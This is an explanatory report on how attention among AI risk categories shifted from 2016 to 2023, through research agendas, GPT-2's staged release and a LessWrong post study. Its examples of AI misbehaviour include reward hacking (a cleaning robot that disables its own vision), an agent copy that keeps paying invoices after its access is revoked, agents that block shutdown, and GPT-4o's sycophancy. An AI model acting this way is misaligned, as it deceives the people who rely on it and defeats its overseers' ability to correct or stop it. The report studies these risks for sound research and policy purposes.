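# Shifts in attention among AI risk categories: misuse, loss of control and unintended consequences

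## The three categories and how attention to them is measured

Researchers and regulators commonly sort the harms from artificial intelligence (AI) systems into three categories. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Unintended consequences are harms that neither the developer nor the user sought. Researchers, companies and governments have rarely given the three equal weight, and the balance has shifted several times since 2016. This balance affects what companies test before they release a model and what legislators write into law.

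Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm, such as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a convincing letter from the victim's bank. The chatbot may be working exactly as its developer intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, groups scams, blackmail, fake intimate images, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons under malicious use.

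Loss of control has fewer everyday examples, so this one is hypothetical. A small firm sets an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) to pay its invoices. The owner revokes its access on Friday, but on Monday she finds a copy still paying invoices from a rented server. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would count as loss of control only if regaining control were impossible or extremely costly, which is probably not the case for one stray invoice program. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses a definition that is broader in another respect. It includes cases where people passively cede control by leaving more and more decisions to AI systems, as well as cases where a system actively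 undermines the controls on it.

Unintended consequences is a broad category that needs splitting into malfunctions, effects on users and diffuse social effects. A malfunction is a failure at the task itself, such as a chatbot inventing a legal precedent or writing code with a bug in it. Effects on users arise while the system works well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a clinical study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of diagnosing with AI help. Diffuse social effects build up across many uses, none of them harmful on its own. The same report cites several studies in which employment fell for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, although research in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment. These problems differ in how easily they are noticed, which matters a good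 deal when measuring attention. A developer can catch a malfunction by reading the output, but detecting a loss of skill requires following users for months, and detecting a change in hiring requires comparing whole occupations over years.

### Where the borders leak

Most of the loss-of-control scenarios that people worry about are unintended, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places loss of control under malfunctions, next to made-up facts and faulty code. There is still a good reason to count it separately, which is that operators who discover an ordinary malfunction can correct the system or switch it off, but in a loss of control they no longer can.

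Loss of control also overlaps with misuse. Someone could build or instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should have fewer restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds emotional attachment to the system as a motive. Bengio and colleagues describe scenarios ranging from accidental to intentional, including a deliberate human decision to release a highly autonomous agent. Passive loss of control overlaps with diffuse social effects. A society that has handed most of its hiring, lending and policing decisions to software may find it very hard to take them back, even though no single handover looked like a loss of control at the time.

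The division between misuse and accident also handles negligence poorly. If a company sells a product knowing it will probably hurt some of its users, "misuse" is wrong because the company doesn't want them hurt, and "accident" is too lenient because it saw the harm coming. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrowed a finer scale from law. It runs from intent through oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (the actor knows there is a chance of harm) and negligence (the actor should have known) to accident, where nobody could have expected the actor to foresee the harm. Anyone using only two categories, malice and mishap, has to put the middle three levels into one or the other.

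### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, AI risks were usually divided into misuse and accidents, with "accident" covering both malfunctions and loss of control. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division left out a great deal, because both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then targets that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous tools and punishment for culprits.

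The misuse and accident perspectives assume that the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently, for example if a user had been less malicious or an engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe held that in many situations the risk would hardly change, because the incentives and circumstances (the "structure") would push someone else into the same act. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. On one reading of the First World War, which they admitted historians still dispute, Europe's railways helped to cause it without malfunctioning or being misused, because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

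AI can change the structure. If better data analysis let a state track its rival's missiles and submarines, the rival might escalate first in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. The fighting that followed need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put monopoly, job displacement and the erosion of privacy in the same group. Structure can also shape AI systems. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018 had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Commentators had initially blamed the car's vision software. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the self-driving unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

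The Uber case is the most persuasive of these because it changes the remedy. Better vision software would not have helped. But the case also exposes a weakness in the idea. Almost any harm can be traced to a structural cause, and a category that includes every harm can't be used to sort them. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, deals with this by treating structure as a perspective on risks of every kind. On that view, no proportion of AI risk can be labelled structural, but one can still ask how much changing the incentives would reduce a particular risk. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, took the structural analysis further. For anyone counting papers or laws, treating structure as a perspective is the more useful development, because structural risk should then cut across the three categories instead of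 being counted as a separate one.

Four years after Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the machine learning researcher David Krueger also criticized dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse, but on different grounds. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility of human extinction or something comparable. Krueger thought most of this risk was structural, like climate change, and expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stopped them. He argued that calling the outcome an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests that someone wanted the disaster, when the person responsible is usually somewhat selfish and willing to accept a little extra risk to everyone for a large private gain. He later clarified that each word has its uses and that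 he objected to treating them as a dichotomy.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that the word "accident" does assign blame when people are talking about products. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. In his view, calling a problem "structural" excuses everyone, because it places the fault in the structure rather than in any particular firm or person. He granted that "accident" can sound blameless outside the context of product launches. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that the language of accidents leads people to think developers merely need to take more care, when incentives are pushing them to take less.

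Other participants defended the distinction on practical grounds. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills people against its operators' wishes from one that kills people because its operators want it to, since newcomers tend to assume that talk of AI catastrophe means the latter. Rob Bensinger proposed a rule for mixed cases: if a would-be dictator builds an AI and fails to make it obey him, the result counts as an accident, because his wishes did not affect what the AI did.

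Shah seems to be right about ordinary usage, since official inquiries into "accidents" often assign blame. But part of Krueger's argument holds. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he told Byrnes, and the two-category scheme has no place for one. Seb Farquhar, another commenter, placed negligent but unwanted disasters between the two categories. The broader term "unintended consequences" can cover them because it depends only on whether anyone sought the harm. However, it also groups harm that nobody foresaw with risks that managers discussed and accepted.

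Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, separated the two. They classified society-wide harms using a decision tree with questions mainly about the creators of an AI technology: whether a unified group is accountable for it, whether the group's members expected a major impact on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they intended harm and, if so, were acting for a state. Each answer either assigns the harm to a type or leads to the next question, so the tree is exhaustive. Critch and Russell pointed out that being exhaustive proves little by itself, since one could also sort harms exhaustively by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month.

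Two of the six types separate risks that the older vocabulary grouped together as accidents. "Bigger than expected" covers technology whose creators foresaw no major impact. In one of the paper's invented stories, a chatbot that helps people talk through stress does well in a six-month trial, then spreads to more than half of people in their twenties. It often advises them to get some distance from their stressors. At this scale, the bot behaves as it did in the trial, but its advice now reaches entire groups of friends, which the trial never recruited. They talk it over and leave their jobs or colleges together.

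"Worse than expected" covers technology its creators meant to have a large and beneficial effect. The story for this category is about an email assistant that drafts replies and privately explains them to the user. The assistant learns from how often people send its drafts. People send more drafts when the explanations make them nervous about offending someone, so the assistant gradually teaches a large part of the population to be guarded and easily hurt. The company had measured how much people used the product but had never asked how they felt.

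Krueger's selfish developer falls under a separate type, "willful indifference". In the paper's example, staff warn that a profitable product is causing problems for its users, but there never seems to be a convenient time to change it.

### Four schemes side by side

Counting is difficult because different schemes use different labels. Besides Critch and Russell's, three schemes come up often. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause: intentional, structural, accidental, or internal to the AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's four risk areas, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three. *The AI risk repository* (2024), another well-known scheme, codes each risk by who caused it, whether they intended it and when it arose, so its labels don't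 match single categories. In the table, an asterisk marks a label that belongs in more than one column.

| Scheme | Misuse | Loss of control | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use*; organizational risks* | Rogue AIs; malicious use*; AI race* | Organizational risks*; AI race* |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal weaponization; state weaponization | Diffusion of responsibility* | Diffusion of responsibility*; bigger than expected; worse than expected; willful indifference |
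| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment*; structural risks* | Mistakes; misalignment*; structural risks* |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunctions*; systemic risks* | Malfunctions*; systemic risks* |

Misuse matches the categories in the four schemes fairly well, although Hendrycks and colleagues put the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents under malicious use and the theft of a model under organizational risks. Loss of control matches less well, because "rogue AIs" is the only label in the four schemes that belongs to it alone. The "AI race" covers both the surrender of control to machines and mass unemployment. Critch and Russell have no branch for loss of control, but one of their stories under "diffusion of responsibility" describes it. Fully automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, people depend on them for basic needs, and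 by the time anyone is sure that the companies have become harmful, nobody can shut them down. Misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims other than those of its developer or user, can lead to a loss of control, but Shah and colleagues also apply the term to a system that gives a confident answer it "knows" to be false.

The same term can also have different meanings in different documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" to mean risks from the wide use of AI across society and the economy, while the European Union's AI Act uses it to mean risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A search for the phrase would count both kinds of risk together.

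### Four ways to measure attention

Nobody can observe attention to a category directly, so people count something that ought to go with it.

The easiest way to measure attention is to count texts. A researcher gathers papers, news stories or forum posts, assigns each to a category and reports the shares. Those shares depend on how the texts are categorized, for the reasons above, and on where the researcher looks. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in which talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it, so a count of newspaper stories alone would have dated the concern too late. Counting also gives a speculative essay the same weight as the report of a three-year trial, and it doesn't show whether anyone acted on either.

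Money and staff are better evidence of commitment, because whoever spends them on one problem gives up the chance to spend them on another. The figures are hard to obtain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have commercial reasons to keep important information private. Even if they published their spending, it would be hard to divide by category. In Shah and colleagues' plan, monitoring and limits on access protect against both malicious users and misaligned systems, so any split of a monitoring team's wages between the two would be a guess. Spending also depends on the type of research, since a laboratory trial with human participants costs far more than a theoretical paper, however worried the funder is about either subject.

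A count of the tests that developers run before a release shows which harms they are prepared to look for, but it misses any harm for which nobody has written a test. In April 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect that its model GPT-4o was excessively sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter and agree with the user. Better tests might catch that fault next time, but they would do less for harms that appear only after months of use or across millions of users. A developer can check in an afternoon whether a model writes working attack code, but not whether doctors will lose a skill. Malfunctions are also easier to test for, since a wrong answer shows up at once. A count of tests will therefore tend to understate concern about effects on users and diffuse social effects, even at a company that takes them seriously.

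Binding rules are the strongest evidence of attention because ignoring them carries a penalty, though they can go unenforced. They are also scarce and tend to come late. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described AI risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few legal regimes beginning to make parts of it mandatory. Counting only AI statutes misses older laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, fraud law covers a fraudulent letter written by a chatbot, and employment law covers a dismissal recommended by software. If an AI statute doesn't mention a harm, the legislature may have overlooked it or thought existing law already covered it.

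### Share and volume

Each of these measures has two versions. Attention volume is the absolute amount of attention a category receives, and attention share is its fraction of the total. In a growing field, the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose researchers publish 600 papers on AI risk in one year, including 150 on unintended consequences, and some years later publish 2,000, including 300 on unintended consequences. The category's volume has doubled, but its share has fallen from 25% to 15%.

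| Invented example | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All papers on AI risk | 600 | 2,000 |
| Papers on unintended consequences (volume) | 150 | 300 |
| Share | 25% | 15% |

The number of papers on the subject doubled, but its share fell by ten percentage points because papers on everything else grew nearly fourfold, from 450 to 1,700. To keep its old share, the subject would have needed 500 papers in the later year.

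The 15% share supports the claim that the field is turning away from unintended consequences, and the 300 papers support the claim that the subject has never had so much study. Both claims are right. Volume is the better guide to whether knowledge is accumulating, because researchers learn more from 300 papers than from 150, however many are published on other subjects. Share is the better guide to how the subject fares when it competes for something fixed, such as a minister's time or the agenda of a two-day summit. A share can also fall without anyone losing interest. Here, nobody stopped working on unintended consequences, but most newcomers chose other subjects.

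A category is neglected if it gets less attention than the problem warrants, which can't be determined from its share or volume of attention alone. That judgment also requires an estimate of how much harm is at stake and how far more work would reduce it. Work on one category can also change how much attention another needs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. If they are right, progress on alignment could leave misuse with too little attention even if the share and volume of attention to misuse stayed the same.

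Published claims about the balance of attention often don't specify these choices. Critch and Russell wrote in 2023 that most papers on society-wide and existential risks had so far concentrated on the misalignment of a single advanced system. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that current research greatly under-emphasises the assessment of AI's effects on society. Both claims are judgements by experienced researchers, given without a count. A count would also depend on how papers are coded. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 later papers in the invented example concern loss of control, and that a second researcher follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in treating loss of control as a kind of malfunction. She would count 400 papers on unintended consequences, or 20%, and half of the apparent decline would disappear, provided that the earlier year had no such papers to reclassify.

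## From accidents to malicious use: research agendas, 2016 to 2019

Research agendas are a rougher guide to attention than a count of papers, but they usually state which problems they leave to others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covered accidents and set misuse aside. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) did the reverse. In 2019, OpenAI held back a language model because it feared misuse. Taken in order, the two papers and OpenAI's decision give the impression that researchers' concern shifted from accidents to misuse.

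### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Public discussion of AI accidents in 2016 often concerned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had introduced a wider audience to the idea that such a system could cause a catastrophe while pursuing a badly chosen goal. According to Burden and colleagues in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), earlier work on the subject was largely theoretical, and later advances in machine learning encouraged more experiments. Amodei and his five co-authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise, and they wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems.

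"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour that can arise from poor design of an AI system, and sorted them by where the design process went wrong. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. Or the designer may know what good behaviour looks like but have no practical way to check it often enough. Or the objective may be right, but the system learns badly from poor data or does damage while trying things out. The paper illustrates all five resulting problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

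| Problem | What goes wrong | The robot's version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things that matter | It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose | Rewarded for finding no mess, it disables its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | People can't check every decision | It has to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone without asking each time |
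| Safe exploration | Experimenting does harm | It tries out a new way of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The setting differs from the one in training | It uses harsh cleaning materials from a factory floor in an office |

The problem of side effects shows what Amodei and colleagues meant by concrete. A designer can't list in advance everything a robot should leave alone, but might instead subtract points whenever the robot changes its surroundings. The simplest penalty is a distance, *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), between the present state of the room and its initial state. But a robot with this penalty would also resist changes that other people make, and might drag the chairs back each time somebody moved them. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, though doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is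 carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence over its environment, using a measure from information theory. They pointed out that a button cutting the power to a million houses would count as a single bit of influence, since the robot can only press it or not. They left the problem open, but defined it clearly enough that a graduate student could have started work on it immediately.

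Accidents in this sense include a wrong medical diagnosis, a language model's offensive output and an overloaded power grid. Amodei and colleagues discussed loss of control only briefly. They mentioned research on agents that might block a human from shutting them down, and warned that people may be unable to correct the harm caused by machines that directly control industrial processes.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed related subjects it did not cover: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. A footnote separates security from abuse. A criminal who fools a face recognition system is attacking a legitimate system, while one who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into websites is abusing the technology. This report counts both as misuse. The list also included discrimination, under fairness, and the economic effects of machine learning, under policy.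 These are usually unintended, so the paper's accident agenda covered certain kinds of malfunction but left out much of what "unintended consequences" includes.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also took a narrow view of causes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of its five problems with real cases to look for what the framework had missed. Because the framework sorts accidents by faults in the technical design, the Uber crash would be hard to place, since the car's engineers had switched off a working brake for commercial reasons.

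### An argument over the word "accident"

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched an ethics research unit in October 2017. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) started from the premise that AI applications should remain under meaningful human control and serve socially beneficial purposes. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that DeepMind had grouped "misuse and unintended consequences" under AI risk, one of several ethical challenges it listed. Tom's Hardware's *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit* listed privacy and fairness, economic impact, governance and accountability, and AI values and morals as separate challenges. DeepMind therefore recognised both misuse and unintended consequences before the Malicious Use report appeared, but it seems to have used "unintended consequences" narrowly,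 because bias and job losses came under other headings.

The comment replied to a proposal that people worried about AI should talk about "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk", on the grounds that "AI risk" made newcomers picture malevolent superintelligence and dismiss the subject as science fiction. Sceptics who rejected "AI risk" often did worry about smaller failures, so the two sides seemed to disagree more than they did. "Accidents" would put all of their concerns on one scale. A self-driving car crash or a racist algorithm in the courts would be near the bottom, a household robot that cooks the cat when told to make dinner would be further up, and an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of a trivial goal would be at the top.

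Other forum members had doubts. One said that "accident" suggests a one-off departure from normal operation, while the worry was about systems that would be destructive when operating normally. Another feared that "accident prevention" would cover most of robotics, since robots often crash into things, and that computer science departments would relabel existing work to attract funding. A third warned that researchers might support accident prevention with self-driving cars in mind, and that advocates would then claim these researchers agreed with them about superintelligence.

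The proposal's author may well have been right that the word "accident" would win over sceptics. But the word rules out malicious intent, which is a serious drawback in a general name for the dangers of AI, though the author counted it as an advantage. Anyone who replaced "AI risk" with it would have left out malicious use, the subject Brundage and colleagues were preparing to write about.

### A report on intentional harm

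*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford that brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The report, which has 26 authors, defines malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It covers only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years.

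*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would change security threats in three ways. Existing attacks would become cheaper, so more people could carry them out against more targets. New attacks would become possible, including attacks on the AI systems that defenders use. And attacks would become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. For example, an email scammer can send the same crude message to a million people, or spend hours researching one victim and writing a convincing letter ("spear phishing"). If software does the research and writing, the scammer can send convincing, personalized letters to many people.

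Brundage and colleagues applied this reasoning to three domains. Digital security covered automated hacking, impersonation with synthetic speech and the poisoning of training data. Physical security covered attacks with drones, including swarms of thousands that no human team could steer, and tampering that makes autonomous vehicles crash. Political security covered mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and manipulated video. The researchers did not settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

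Like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the report states its limits explicitly. Brundage and colleagues wrote that the AI safety literature dealt with unintended harms, while they would deal with the intentional use of AI to cause harm. They also excluded indirect threats, such as those from mass unemployment, and dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as competitors cutting corners on safety. They called these threats real, important and urgent.

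*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* justified its new subject by saying that earlier work on the social implications of AI had paid more attention to "unintentional forms of AI misuse such as algorithmic bias". This is an odd use of "misuse", since a biased algorithm is normally a malfunction. The paper also didn't count earlier publications to support the comparison. The claim still seems plausible, because the paper could cite mentions of malicious use at a congressional hearing and in government reports, but no comprehensive analysis of it.

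"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) urged researchers to reconsider how openly they published, and suggested assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern. This recommendation was soon tested in practice.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, it could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. AI researchers often published such models in full, but OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version. It cited concerns about four malicious applications: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and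 phishing. All four fall within the digital and political domains of the Malicious Use report.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It acknowledged that other researchers were technically able to reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to gain time for discussion. In May it adopted "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It also shared the unreleased versions with selected research partners.

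| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's assessment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Misuse of the full model is a concern |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the smallest version but much less so than the largest; many others could train something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups have replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

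OpenAI reported some research that supported releasing the full GPT-2 model and some that weighed against it. In August, it described work at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, as a propagandist presumably would. By November, the Cornell researchers had given the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of ten and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small gap as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

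Detection was also still unreliable. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output and considered this too low to rely on alone. For example, if a website received 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 950 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 4,950 genuine ones.

OpenAI reported seeing some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual misuse. It added that it could not be aware of every threat. This was limited evidence because the public had not yet had access to the full model. OpenAI had been able to observe only nine months of use of the smallest version and about three months of the 774-million-parameter version. The lack of observed misuse could mean that the original fear was exaggerated, that the smaller versions were too poor to be worth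 a spammer's time, or that spammers kept quiet.

Critics responded before this evidence was available. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, which fast.ai published the day after the announcement, presented the case for releasing the model because that side had received little thoughtful input. It took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, and agreed with Brundage and colleagues that judging malicious use takes people from several fields. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed other critics' accusation that the company was trying to generate hype. The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of news coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded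 to the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakes possible, by arguing that fakes had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

The case for delay depended on nobody else releasing an equivalent model first. In August, OpenAI could still say that nobody had publicly released a model of the full size, and that two other teams had adopted similar staged approaches. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was continuing with its plan to give the field a complete test case. The final stage of the delay can't have protected the public from much. Staged release lasted longer as a precedent, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that some researchers still recommended it, although in 2022 the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion had leaked 12 days after its developer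 began offering hosted access.

The decision to withhold GPT-2 is nevertheless better evidence of attention to misuse than the 2018 report, because OpenAI acted on the concern and lost some standing among researchers as a result. OpenAI gave less prominence to unintended harm. It worried about "biased" language in its first announcement, worked with the University of Oregon on tests for bias, and published a document describing the model's known problems. But it put malicious applications first when explaining why it was withholding the model.

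### New worries or new authors?

The author lists suggest that attention to misuse grew more because new people joined the field than because existing researchers changed their minds. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the Malicious Use report. The report's other 24 authors had not worked on the earlier paper, and several came from organisations concerned with security or digital rights, such as the Center for a New American Security and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Amodei also signed the GPT-2 announcement, as did Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who had co-written the 2018 report. He had not changed his mind about misuse, since *Concrete Problems* had already described research on abuse as urgent and promising in 2016.

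The arguments for AI risk were also changing. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) traces the change from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which combined a focus on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend), an assumption that AI capabilities would jump suddenly, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. The sudden jump was essential to this argument, because with gradual progress people could learn from the failures of weaker systems, and no single system could easily overpower the rest. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the researcher Katja Grace dropped this assumption but kept the focus on alignment. They argued that misaligned systems could cause human values to lose their influence over the future even if progress was gradual. Other people pointed to dangers unrelated to alignment, including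 misuse, war between great powers and competition that erodes human values.

Adamczewski thought it was often unclear which of these arguments motivated the people who prioritized AI. This makes it hard to say that anyone moved from one worry to another. A reader of the essay suggested instead that some people in 2010 surely already thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and that the community included more of them by 2019.

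That explanation fits the author lists better than the idea that researchers changed their minds. The amount of work on misuse evidently rose between 2016 and 2019. The three documents aren't enough to tell whether the share of work on accidents fell, because they don't show how many researchers were working on reward hacking or side effects by the end of the period.

Neither agenda drew attention to diffuse social effects. Amodei and colleagues left the economic consequences of AI to policy researchers, and Brundage and colleagues excluded mass unemployment and competitive pressure as indirect. Allan Dafoe, one of the 2018 report's 26 authors, returned to competitive pressure in 2019, when he and Zwetsloot argued for a structural perspective on AI risk.

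## A forum's change of subject after ChatGPT, 2021 to 2023

Counting posts on a public forum can show how much discussion each risk received, which three documents can't. LessWrong, founded by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has been one of the main places to argue about AI risk for more than a decade. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Researchers classified 884 LessWrong posts from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after, and concluded that the forum had shifted towards more immediate risks, chiefly the misuse of existing systems.

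LessWrong's members are an unusual group. Among the 558 who answered a 2023 survey, the median age was 29 and more than half worked in computing. Moderators review newcomers' first contributions, and votes from established members count for more. A change of subject there is some evidence about people who were already worried about AI, but little about the public.

### Sorting posts by example

The researchers collected posts under two tags, "ai-risk" and "alignment", from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023. They started without fixed categories and used software to group the posts and comments into 108 topics. They then read 20 popular texts from two topics that seemed to change around the releases. One of these topics was mostly about "bad actors", meaning people who use language models to do harm, although the researchers had expected it to be about AI systems acting on their own because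 "actor" was among its typical words.

They named this topic "tangible" risk. It covered current systems, mostly their misuse, for example to write malware. They named the other topic "abstract" risk. It covered the danger from a future AI acting on its own, as in the well-known scenario of a superintelligence that converts the world into paperclips. The researchers then read six more posts closely and chose one especially vivid example of each kind. The tangible example reported that someone with a small budget could undo the safety training of an openly published model. The abstract example argued that a randomly chosen plan to achieve a superhuman feat would very probably kill everyone.

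To classify all 884 posts, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk. They used a small language model to turn each post and sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and measured how close each post was to each sentence. A post's score for a category was 70% its best match and 30% its average match. For example, a post with a best tangible match of 0.50 and an average of 0.20 has a tangible score of 0.41. If its abstract score is 0.37, it counts as tangible, with a "lean" of 0.04.

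Three people then classified 40 of the posts by hand and settled their differences in discussion. The software matched their final answer on 34 of the 40, or 85%. The coders had agreed with one another about 80% of the time before the discussion, with a kappa of 0.615. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.)

The researchers pointed out that 85% is higher than 80%, but the first figure is how often the software matched the final answer, and the second is how often two coders agreed with each other. If each coder had matched the final answer 89% of the time and made mistakes independently, any two would have agreed only about 80% of the time. So the software was probably no better than a person, and may have been slightly worse. It was tested on only 40 posts, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about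 71% to 93%.

### A larger share for tangible risk

Tangible posts rose from 28.5% of the total in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. Abstract posts remained the majority, and their number probably grew. The researchers reported only shares, but if the forum became busier, their significance test implies roughly 280 posts in the first year and 600 in the second. Abstract posts would then have increased from about 200 to about 360.

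Many posts mixed the two kinds of risk, so the researchers also measured how far each post leaned towards one or the other. They dropped posts whose winning score was below 0.35, because the software seemed to make more mistakes on low-scoring posts. Among the remaining 55%, the average lean moved by 0.044 towards tangible risk after ChatGPT. Dividing this shift by the typical spread of the scores gives an effect size, or *d*, of 0.41. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average post after ChatGPT leaned further towards tangible risk than about 66% of the posts before it.

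The effect after GPT-4 was smaller, at 0.29, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers raised the cutoff to 0.45. One would expect a smaller effect even if GPT-4 mattered just as much, because the period "before GPT-4" already included three and a half months of ChatGPT.

The researchers were too generous in describing these figures as error-corrected and in calling 0.41 their most conservative estimate. The software misclassified six of the 40 test posts, and half of those six scored below 0.25, so only about three posts support using a cutoff. A high score also doesn't mean that a post clearly belongs to one category, because the post may resemble both sets of sentences. The cutoff seems to have enlarged the effect, since on the same bell-curve assumption, a rise from 28.5% to 39.5% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.30.

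### One community or two?

The researchers checked whether the shift came from a new group of members with different worries. They reported that, when posts with low scores were included, 94% of authors had written about both kinds of risk. Among the most clear-cut posts, the overlap was 2.3%. They concluded that LessWrong had one shared discussion, in which most people covered both subjects and only a few kept to one.

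The 94% figure is difficult to reconcile with the rest of the study. The original collection held 901 posts by 454 authors. If 94% of them, or 427 people, wrote about both kinds, each would have needed at least one tangible post, but the study classified fewer than 350 posts as tangible. Joint authorship might explain part of the gap. The researchers may also have left out people who posted only once, or counted ambiguous posts as both kinds. Either way, the finding is weaker than it looks.

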